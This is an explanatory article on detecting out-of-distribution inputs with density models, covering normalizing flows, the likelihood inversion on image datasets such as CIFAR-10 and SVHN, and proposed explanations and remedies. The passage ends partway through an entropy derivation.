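# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with generative models and density-based scores

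## What is unsupervised out-of-distribution detection, and how can a density model do it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection recognises inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a model's training data. Inputs that do come from it are called in-distribution (ID). A network that classifies photographs of animals will also return the name of an animal for a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence. A detector placed in front of that network decides whether an input resembles the training data closely enough for the network's answer to be trusted.

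In the unsupervised version of the task, the designer has only a sample $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ from one distribution, with no class labels and no examples of what the detector should reject. The designer uses this sample to build a detection score $s(x)$, a number that is higher for more suspicious inputs, and picks a threshold above which the detector flags an input. Detectors that do use class labels compute the score from a classifier's outputs. The simplest of these flag inputs whose highest class probability is low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) tabulates this score and many others.

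Statisticians call much the same problem anomaly, outlier or novelty detection. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) uses an example to distinguish the three terms. If the training distribution is cats, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. The review then drops the distinction because the methods are essentially the same. The LaPerm is still ID, however rare it is, so a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm.

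### Bishop's proposal

Christopher Bishop proposed the density-based approach in 1994, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. In industrial applications, it was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use, and he saw inputs unlike the training data as an important source of error. He described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty and tested it on a system that monitors oil flow in multiphase pipelines.

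Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, restate his rule: estimate the density $p(x)$ of the training data, accept every point whose density exceeds some threshold $\lambda$, and set $\lambda$ so that the accepted region holds a chosen share of the distribution, say 95%. Infinitely many regions hold 95% of a distribution. One could take a bell curve and cut a sliver out of the middle. Bishop's rule selects the region with the smallest volume, which Ruff and colleagues write as

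$$C_\alpha = \{x : p(x) > \tau_\alpha\},$$

the smallest set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The usual detection score is then the negative log-likelihood, $s(x) = -\log p(x)$. Taking the logarithm leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, and the minus sign makes low density look suspicious.

In practice, the designer sets the threshold using held-out ID data. Suppose she has 1,000 held-out images and will tolerate false alarms on 5% of ID inputs. She scores all the images and puts the threshold just below the 50th highest detection score. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes the same procedure. This procedure controls only the false alarm rate. The share of OOD inputs that go undetected remains unknown, because the designer has no OOD inputs to measure it with.

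The rule also assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space. If we also knew the density of the OOD data, $p_{\text{novel}}(x)$, the best test at a given false alarm rate would threshold the ratio $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_{\text{novel}}(x)$. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests that *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) applies to this problem. Thresholding $p_{\text{data}}$ alone treats the denominator as a constant, so it implies a uniform density for OOD inputs. Ruff and colleagues point out that several well-known unsupervised methods make this assumption implicitly. It is false for images, because nearly all possible arrays of pixels look like static, while the OOD images people care about are photographs or drawings of something.

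### Density and probability

A density is probability per unit of volume. Integrating it over a region gives the probability of that region, $P(\Omega) = \int_\Omega p(x)\,dx$, and the probability of any single point of a continuous variable is zero. Densities can exceed 1, and they depend on the units. If heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the density at the peak is about 5.7 per metre, or 0.057 per centimetre, but the probability of any given range of heights is the same in both units.

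A region can therefore have very high density and still hold almost no probability if it is small enough. This matters in practice in spaces with thousands of dimensions. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) stress that the density at one point cannot be interpreted as a probability. They use "log-likelihood" for the logarithm of a model's density at any input, ID or not, and this usage is now common.

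Most of the models in this field learn by maximum likelihood: training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise $\sum_n \log p(x_n;\theta)$ over the training sample. This is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution $p^*$ to the model, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, because

$$\mathrm{KL}[p^* \,\|\, p_\theta] = -\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x;\theta)] - H[p^*]$$

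and the entropy $H[p^*]$ does not depend on the model. Only training points enter the sum. The objective constrains the density elsewhere in just one way: the total must integrate to 1, so density granted to one region is density taken from others.

### The change-of-variables formula

A normalizing flow is a density model built from an invertible function. The review *Normalizing Flows* (2019) defines it as the transformation of a simple distribution, such as a standard normal, into a complicated one by a sequence of invertible and differentiable maps. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, note that one needs to specify only the simple distribution and the maps.

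The density follows from a bookkeeping argument. Take a single variable and an increasing function $z = f(x)$ whose output has the known density $p_Z$. The function carries a short interval of length $dx$ around $x$ to an interval of length $dz$ around $z$. Both intervals contain the same events, so they have the same probability, $p_X(x)\,dx = p_Z(z)\,dz$, and therefore

$$p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x))\left|\frac{dz}{dx}\right|.$$

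The absolute value takes care of decreasing functions. With $D$ variables the interval becomes a small box, and the factor by which $f$ changes the volume of the box is the absolute determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of $f$. In logarithms,

$$\log p_X(x) = \underbrace{\log p_Z(f(x))}_{\text{latent term}} + \underbrace{\log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|}_{\text{volume term}}.$$

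The latent term is the log-density of the latent vector $z = f(x)$ under the simple distribution. The volume term accounts for local stretching.

The flow $z = (x-2)/0.5$, where $z$ is standard normal, is simple enough to work by hand. The latent term is $-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) - z^2/2$. The derivative $dz/dx$ is 2 everywhere, so the volume term is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

| $x$ | $z$ | Latent term | Volume term | Log-density |
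|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.919 | +0.693 | −0.226 |
| 2.5 | 1 | −1.419 | +0.693 | −0.726 |
| 4 | 4 | −8.919 | +0.693 | −8.226 |

A standard normal has 95% of its probability between −1.96 and 1.96. At those edges, the log-density of $x$ is −2.15. A detector with a threshold of −2.15 accepts every $x$ from 1.02 to 2.98, so it accepts 2.5 and flags 4.

During training, raising one term tends to lower the other. Replacing the divisor 0.5 with 0.25 would double the stretching and raise the volume term by another 0.693 at every point, but it would also move $x = 2.5$ from $z = 1$ to $z = 2$, which lowers the latent term by 1.5. Maximum likelihood sets the divisor to the standard deviation of the data. Here the volume term is the same for every input, so it does not affect which inputs look suspicious. In flows trained on images, it usually varies from one image to the next, so it can change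 their ranking.

### Coupling layers

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $D = 3{,}072$ values. The determinant of a general matrix of that size takes on the order of $D^3$ operations, roughly 29 billion, for every image and every layer. The affine coupling layer avoids this cost. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) introduces it. Split the input into a part $x_a$, which the layer copies, and a part $x_b$, which it rescales and shifts:

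$$y_a = x_a, \qquad y_b = \exp(s(x_a)) \odot x_b + t(x_a).$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication element by element, and $s$ and $t$ (the scale and the shift; this $s$ has nothing to do with the detection score) are the outputs of neural networks that see only the copied part. The copied values do not depend on the others, and each rescaled value depends on only one member of its own group. The Jacobian is therefore triangular, with ones and the factors $\exp(s_j)$ on its diagonal. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal, which gives

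$$\log\left|\det\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right| = \sum_j s_j(x_a),$$

with one term for each rescaled value.

The derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) reduces the computation to adding up the outputs of one network.

For example, suppose $x = (1, 3)$ and the networks return $s(1) = 0.5$ and $t(1) = -2$. The layer outputs $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 3e^{0.5} - 2 \approx 2.946$, and its log-determinant is 0.5. To invert the layer, we feed $y_1 = 1$ to the same networks and compute $x_2 = (y_2 + 2)/e^{0.5} = 3$. This doesn't require inverting the networks, so they can be as complicated as we like.

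A single coupling layer leaves part of its input unchanged, so flows stack many layers and change the split between them. The layers' log-determinants add up. A layer that only shifts, with $s = 0$, preserves volume, so its log-determinant is zero. The two flows that recur in the detection literature are Real NVP and its successor Glow, which mixes the colour and feature channels with a learned invertible matrix between coupling layers.

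### Bits per dimension

Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A continuous density model trained on them can increase the likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower spikes on those 256 values. To prevent this, Kirichenko and colleagues add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel, a standard step called dequantization.

Papers then report likelihoods in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of input values:

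$$\mathrm{bpd}(x) = -\frac{\ln p(x)}{D \ln 2}.$$

A lower score means a higher likelihood. A model that spreads its density evenly over all pixel values scores exactly 8, the number of bits a computer uses to store each value. The score depends on the pixel scale, so dividing the pixels by 256 without correcting for the change would turn that 8 into 0.

Dividing by $D$ makes enormous differences in density look small. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a reduced version of Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and measured an average of 3.464 bits per dimension on test images from the same set, or about 10,640 bits per image. The average on the training images was 3.386. The gap of 0.078 amounts to about 240 bits per image, or a typical density ratio of $2^{240}$. Because the training images score lower than unseen ones, the threshold has to come from held-out data. A threshold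 fitted to the training images would be too low and would wrongly flag more new ID images than intended.

### Density models other than coupling flows

An autoregressive model puts the pixels in some order and predicts each from those before it. The chain rule of probability makes the product exact:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

PixelCNN, the usual example for images, processes them row by row. It can output a probability for each of the 256 possible values of a pixel. The sum of the log probabilities of the observed pixel values is then the log probability of the image, without any added noise.

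A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that a latent vector $z$, usually of much lower dimension than the image, generates $x$ through a decoder $p(x \mid z)$. The likelihood is then an integral over all possible $z$, which no one can compute exactly for a neural decoder. A second network, the encoder $q(z \mid x)$, guesses which latent vectors could have produced $x$, and yields a lower bound:

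$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)].$$

The expectation measures how well the decoder reconstructs the input, and the divergence penalizes latent vectors that are unusual under the prior $p(z)$. The gap between the two sides equals the divergence of the encoder's approximation from the true posterior, and it varies by input. A detector that uses the bound as its score therefore can't distinguish low likelihood from a poor approximation by the encoder. Nalisnick and colleagues gave this as one reason for focusing their analysis on flows, whose likelihood is exact.

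Continuous flows replace the stack of layers by a differential equation. A network $v(x,t)$ gives a velocity at every point and time, and a sample drifts from noise at $t=0$ to data at $t=1$ along $dx/dt = v(x,t)$. Where the velocity field spreads points apart the density falls, at the rate of the field's divergence, so

$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt,$$

and the integral does the work of the volume term. Flow matching is a cheap way to train $v$. One draws a noise vector $x_0$ and a training image $x_1$, picks a random point $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ on the straight line between them, and fits $v(x_t,t)$ to the direction $x_1 - x_0$ by least squares. The training never evaluates a likelihood. Someone who wants one has to integrate the equation backwards from the image afterwards, normally with a random estimate of the divergence. Diffusion models, which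 generate images by removing noise in steps, are close relatives.

Generative adversarial networks learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They give no tractable density, so Nalisnick and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers evaluate a detector on OOD data that it never saw in training. The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random ID input, with ties counting one half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score OOD inputs as less anomalous than ID inputs.

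For example, the one-dimensional flow above gives three ID inputs at 2.1, 2.5 and 1.2 negative log-densities of 0.25, 0.73 and 1.51. It gives three OOD inputs at 4, 3.2 and 1.8 negative log-densities of 8.23, 3.11 and 0.31. The scores 8.23 and 3.11 each exceed all three ID scores, while 0.31 exceeds only 0.25. Seven of the nine pairs of one OOD and one ID input are therefore in the right order, and the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Both misordered pairs involve the OOD input at 1.8, which lies where the ID density is high. Any density threshold that flags it would also flag most of the ID inputs.

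AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a user has to pick one. The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching at least 95% of the three OOD inputs means catching all three, so the threshold must drop to 0.31. The detector then also flags two of the three ID inputs, a rate of 67%. Some papers use the same name for the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. That share would be one in three here, and results under the two definitions are not comparable.

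The difficulty of the test depends on the OOD data. Far-OOD data hardly resembles the training data, such as images of house numbers when the training data is photographs of animals and vehicles. Near-OOD data resembles it closely, such as photographs of other kinds of animals. Similarity in meaning does not always match similarity in pixels. Ruff and colleagues observe that a dog may be closer in raw pixels to a cat with similar fur than cats of different breeds are to one another.

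Group detection is a different and easier task, in which the detector judges a whole batch at once. Averaging over many inputs reveals shifts too small to detect in a single input. A batch can also be unusual even if each input in it is ordinary, as with a hundred photographs of the same truck. Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications inputs do not arrive in batches that are all ID or all OOD. The figures in this field refer to single inputs unless a result is explicitly about groups.

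### The image datasets

A handful of public image collections, most of them made for training classifiers, serve in nearly all the experiments:

- **MNIST**: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels.
- **FashionMNIST**: greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in the same format as MNIST.
- **CIFAR-10**: colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels.
- **SVHN**: house numbers cropped from street photographs, also in colour and 32 by 32 pixels.
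- **CelebA**: photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers shrink to whatever size the model takes.

The usual experiment trains a model on one image dataset and uses the test images of another, at the same size, as the OOD data. The most common pairs are FashionMNIST (clothing) with MNIST (digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs) with SVHN (house numbers), largely because Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on the first dataset in each pair gave higher likelihood to the second.

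## Do generative models give unfamiliar images a lower likelihood?

Often they do not. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave much higher likelihood to the house numbers in the SVHN test set than to the animals and vehicles in its training data. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST likewise gave higher likelihood to MNIST digits than to clothing. Researchers call this likelihood inversion, or the likelihood paradox.

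| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The gap between 3.464 and 2.389 bits per value amounts to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values, while CIFAR-10's own training and test images differ by only about 240 bits. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, with 784 values per image, the difference is about 880 bits. In the histograms, the whole SVHN distribution sits at higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 distribution, so a few extreme images can't explain the gap between their averages.

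The training data does affect likelihood. A Glow trained on SVHN encodes a house number in about 1,020 fewer bits than the Glow trained on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 model encodes house numbers in 3,300 fewer bits than photographs, which is a much larger difference.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured what this does to a detector that uses the negative log-likelihood as its detection score:

| Training data | OOD data | AUROC, Real NVP | AUROC, Glow |
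|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.691 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |

When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the house number had the higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs. The effect doesn't hold in reverse, since the same models trained on SVHN or MNIST detect the other dataset almost perfectly. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would therefore fix detection in the first three rows but ruin it in the last two, and a designer without OOD data can't tell which case applies.

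Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion with other datasets and models. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. (CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but a hundred kinds of objects.) PixelCNN and a VAE also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, and MNIST a higher likelihood than FashionMNIST. PixelCNN has neither a latent vector nor a volume term, so the cause can't be peculiar to flows. Stopping training early would not have helped, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glows barely changed the results.

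The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 was also tested on artificial images. It gave a uniform grey image 0.589 bits per dimension, which is a higher likelihood than any of the real datasets received, and gave random static 15.773. A density spread evenly over all possible images would give 8, so Glow does assign static a very low likelihood. The likelihood fails to flag unfamiliar images that are smoother or plainer than the training data.

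### Is the volume term to blame?

In the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the latent term of the log-likelihood was slightly lower for SVHN, as one would hope for unfamiliar images. But the volume term was clearly higher for SVHN, by enough to make the total log-likelihood higher too.

Nalisnick and colleagues also suspected the volume term because maximising it pushes the flow to be more sensitive to small changes in the input, and regularization methods have long penalised that sensitivity.

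To test the suspicion, they built a Glow whose volume term is the same for every input. They replaced the affine coupling layers with layers that only shift, and kept the learned matrices $U_k$ that mix the channels. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$, the volume term is then $HW\sum_k \log|\det U_k|$, which does not depend on $x$. Only the latent term can affect the ranking, yet SVHN still received a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. The latent term therefore ranks the datasets wrongly in this flow, although it ranked them correctly in the original Glow, where the inversion came from the volume term.

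### What the variances predict

The constant-volume flow is simple enough to analyse. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution and $q$ some other distribution, and suppose that both have the same mean $x_0$. Expanding the model's log-density to second order around $x_0$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\},$$

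where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so data with a smaller spread stays closer to the top and has a higher average.

A standard normal model shows how large this effect can be. Under this model, data with mean 0 and variance $v$ has an average log-density of $-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) - v/2$ per dimension. Data with variance 0.5 therefore scores 0.25 higher per dimension than data with variance 1, even though the model is exactly right for the latter. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference is 768 natural-log units, or about 1,100 bits.

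For the constant-volume Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues reduce the right-hand side to

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[\alpha_1^2(61.9-49.6) + \alpha_2^2(59.2-52.7) + \alpha_3^2(68.1-53.6)\right].$$

Each bracket holds the variance of CIFAR-10 minus that of SVHN in one colour channel, summed over the image. The factors $\alpha_c$ depend on the mixing matrices, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent distribution. Since $\alpha_c^2$ cannot be negative, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights training finds. This would explain why ensembles and early stopping make no difference. They summarise the result by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and less variance.

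The formula makes other correct predictions. Swapping the two datasets flips the sign, which matches the asymmetry. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets, and a model trained on it does give the others higher likelihood. In the most direct check, shrinking the variance by moving all pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

The argument is still rough, as Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge. The means are only approximately equal, differing by up to 38 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The derivation treats the shifts as constants, although neural networks compute them from the input. It also assumes that pixels are uncorrelated. This is the most troubling assumption, because neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated and flows depend on that correlation.

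### What coupling layers learn

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the coupling layers. They call the pixels that a layer transforms "masked", and we can write the transformation as

$$y_b = e^{s}\,(x_b - m),$$

where a network computes both $m$ and $s$ from the copied pixels. (This is the affine layer from before, with the shift $t = -m e^{s}$.) Here $m$ acts as a prediction of the masked pixel, and the layer stretches whatever error remains.

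A pixel with prediction error $r$ whose output goes straight into the latent vector contributes a volume term $s$ and a latent term $-\tfrac12 r^2e^{2s}$ to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. Their sum is largest when $e^s = 1/|r|$, where it equals $-\ln|r| - \tfrac12$. Halving the error therefore raises the log-likelihood by one bit per pixel. On this simplified account, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between SVHN and CIFAR-10 means that prediction errors are about half as large on SVHN.

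It also suggests why the inversion moved from the volume term to the latent term in the constant-volume experiment. An ordinary flow can turn small errors into a large volume term. When the volume change is fixed, small errors instead produce small latent values, which raise the latent term.

In the usual checkerboard mask, every masked pixel has copied pixels on all sides, so the easiest prediction is that it resembles them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small Real NVP with two coupling layers on FashionMNIST and found that its predictions were also accurate on MNIST digits, which were not in its training data. The stretching was largest on backgrounds and patches of a single colour. Flows like Real NVP and Glow also use masks that hide whole channels, but they first rearrange the image so that each channel holds a subsampled copy of it, and the network again predicts pixels from their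 neighbours.

The latent vectors are consistent with this explanation. Arranging the latent values in the shape of the image and averaging them over 40 draws of the dequantization noise plainly reveals the edges of the original. In another test, the researchers took a Real NVP trained on CelebA, replaced the latent values for a 10-by-10 square in the middle of an image with fresh noise, and ran the flow in reverse. It put a face in the square and left the surroundings almost intact, even when the image was from SVHN or CIFAR-10. So the flow had learned something about faces, but it could represent most of an unfamiliar image well without using that knowledge.

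### Layers that pass information to each other

Neighbouring pixels are only part of the explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a Real NVP with three coupling layers and horizontal masks, so that each layer had to transform one half of the image using only the other half. The top of a handwritten digit can't be reliably predicted from its bottom, especially by a network trained on pictures of clothing. As expected, the first layer's prediction was poor, but the second and third layers reproduced their masked halves almost perfectly, for digits as well as clothing.

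The first layer must therefore have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation. It raises the likelihood of any image whose content the layers can encode and decode, which is easy when the image has large areas of a single colour. They suspect it also occurs with standard masks, where it is harder to see.

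If these two mechanisms cause the inversion, then obstructing them should weaken it. The researchers first compared three masks in flows of identical size with eight coupling layers:

- With the checkerboard mask, MNIST scored above FashionMNIST and SVHN above CelebA.
- With the horizontal mask, the OOD data kept the higher average, but the ID data moved up in the ranking.
- A new cycle mask divides the image into quadrants and transforms each using only the one before it, so information takes a long route back to where it started. FashionMNIST now scored above MNIST on average, while CelebA remained slightly below SVHN.

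They then restricted the networks inside the coupling layers by passing their signals through a bottleneck of $l$ numbers. With $l$ set to 100, 50 or 10, models trained on FashionMNIST gave it higher likelihood than MNIST. Narrower bottlenecks lowered the likelihood of MNIST and left that of FashionMNIST about the same. The ranking also improved for models trained on CelebA, but SVHN still received slightly higher likelihood. The interventions shift the likelihoods in the predicted direction, which is good evidence for the mechanisms, but they do not produce a reliable detector.

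### Why the training objective allows it

Ordinary flows can tell the datasets apart when trained to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a Real NVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, until each image in the second fell below a fixed level. The flow very clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and FashionMNIST from MNIST.

This "negative training" needs examples of the OOD data, so an unsupervised detector can't use it. It also doesn't carry over well to other OOD data. A flow trained to reject CelebA gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and a flow trained to reject SVHN did the same with CelebA.

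So flows can make the distinction, but maximum likelihood doesn't require them to. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density $p$, finite training set, finite set of OOD points and number $c$, there is another density $p'$ that equals $p$ at every training point and is at least $c$ at every OOD point.

The proof moves probability around. Draw a ball around each training point, small enough that the balls together hold a probability $P(S)$ of at most one half. Keep $p$ inside them. Then draw tiny balls around the OOD points with a total volume of $1/(2c)$, and spread the remaining probability evenly over these. The density there is

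$$2c\,(1 - P(S)) \ge c.$$

$p'$ is zero everywhere else. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the objective does not favor either one. The architecture and the training procedure determine where the rest of the probability goes.

Taken literally, the construction is artificial. It gives zero density to almost every new ID image, so a check on held-out data would reveal the problem. A milder version would pass that check. It mixes 99% of the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the Glow trained on SVHN. For any CIFAR-10 image, whether or not it was in the training set, the mixture uses at most 0.015 bits more than the CIFAR-10 Glow alone. It would use at most about 6,330 bits on average to encode house numbers, compared with about 10,640 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The 0.015-bit difference is far too small to notice when comparing models, but the inversion would be larger than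 the one Nalisnick and colleagues observed.

### Features that all images share

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing whole models. They argue that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image, learn local regularities common to all natural images, and that these regularities largely determine the likelihood.

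The choice of training data has little effect on how Glow ranks images by likelihood. Separate Glows were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small pictures, and the rank correlation between the likelihoods from any two of these models exceeded 0.96. A Glow trained on house numbers thus ranks images almost exactly as a Glow trained on photographs does, with smooth images near the top. This helps explain why SVHN-trained models detect out-of-distribution images almost perfectly, since house numbers get the highest likelihoods from these models too, and here they are the in-distribution images.

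Crude statistics reproduce much of Glow's ranking of images by likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues took the difference between each pixel and the mean of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, estimated the probability of each difference with a histogram, and added up the log-probabilities over the image. This sum had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. For small Glows trained only on 8-by-8 patches, the correlation between their likelihoods and the full model's was above 0.95.

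They also separated local texture from recognisable content. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. A picture that combines the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another mostly resembles the second. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

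Replacing the convolutional blocks with fully connected ones, which have no built-in preference for local structure, raised the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST from 0.15 to 0.81. But the new model fit the clothing images much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9. A better likelihood on held-out in-distribution data therefore doesn't indicate a better detector.

Schirrmeister and colleagues derive two detection scores from their analysis. The first uses the structure of Glow, which works at three scales. After each of the first two, Glow sets aside some of the variables as final latent values and continues with the rest, so the log-likelihood is a sum of three contributions, one from each scale. When the researchers swapped latent values between a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image, the last scale determined which kind of object appeared. Its contribution also correlated much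 less between models trained on different datasets, at 0.26 on average compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. The first score therefore uses only the last contribution and discards the two that dominate the total.

The other score compares two models. It subtracts the log-likelihood under a Glow trained on Tiny Images from that under the Glow trained on the ID data, so that whatever all images have in common largely cancels. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROCs were:

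| OOD data | Full likelihood | Last scale | Difference from general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.929 | 0.939 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.600 | 0.668 |

Both scores correct the inversion on SVHN, but neither does well on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, where the images have similar textures and only the objects differ. The comparison with a general model also needs a suitable general dataset. On brain scans, with one type of MRI image as ID data and three others as OOD data, subtracting the Tiny Images model's log-likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.533 to 0.683. Using a general model trained on all four types of scan raised it to 0.783, but training that model requires scans of the OOD types.

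The researchers raised the scores further by training the in-distribution model to assign lower likelihood to Tiny Images, and the last-scale AUROC on CIFAR-100 reached 0.854. They call this setting unsupervised because it uses no class labels, but the model now learns from outside images as examples of what to reject.

### Newer models and other kinds of data

The inversion also occurs in newer types of models than those in which researchers first found it. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reports that a diffusion model gave SVHN higher estimated likelihoods than CIFAR-10. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) report an AUROC of 0.105 on the same pair for a continuous flow trained by flow matching. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still lists the inversion as a limit on likelihood-based detection.

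The answer does depend on the architecture, though. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) used a residual flow, which has no coupling layers or masks. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.026, even worse than Glow's, so masked prediction cannot be the only cause of inversion. But its AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST, one of the two classic failures, was 0.880, meaning that the unfamiliar images usually got the lower likelihood.

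Unfamiliar inputs get a lower likelihood more consistently in tabular data than in images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Real NVP on one class from each of two particle-physics datasets, with 15 and 50 features, and treated the other class as OOD. The AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest mean AUROC, 0.858, and the next best detector had 0.836.

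Their claim that inversion is rare in such data rests on an unusual definition. They count a failure only if enough other detectors beat the flow and each does so by more than a set margin, so a single narrow win is enough to exclude a case. On a dataset called yeast, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but the case did not count because one of the detectors that beat it was ahead by only 0.0002. Most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5 there, which suggests that the dataset is simply hard.

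The flow's high average doesn't depend on that definition, and Kim and colleagues offer a plausible reason for it. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, and those features are less correlated than pixels. A flow trained on them has fewer values over which small advantages can add up, and it has no neighboring pixels to help it predict each value.

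## Would a perfect density model solve the problem?

If the training distribution could never produce the OOD inputs, a perfect density model would give them zero density, and a threshold just above zero would catch them all. If the training distribution could produce them, even very rarely, their density might still exceed that of ordinary training images. Several papers therefore argue that likelihood inversion can occur even in a perfectly trained model. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, disagree and attribute the inversion to errors in the trained models.

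### The entropy of the data

The average log-likelihood of a dataset depends on how well the model fits it, but also on how predictable the data is. Let $P$ be the ID distribution, $Q$ the OOD distribution with density $q$, and $P_\theta$ the model with density $p_\theta$. The identity that links maximum likelihood to the Kullback–Leibler divergence holds for OOD data as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)] = -H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

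Subtracting this from the same equation for $P$ gives the gap that a likelihood detector relies on:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

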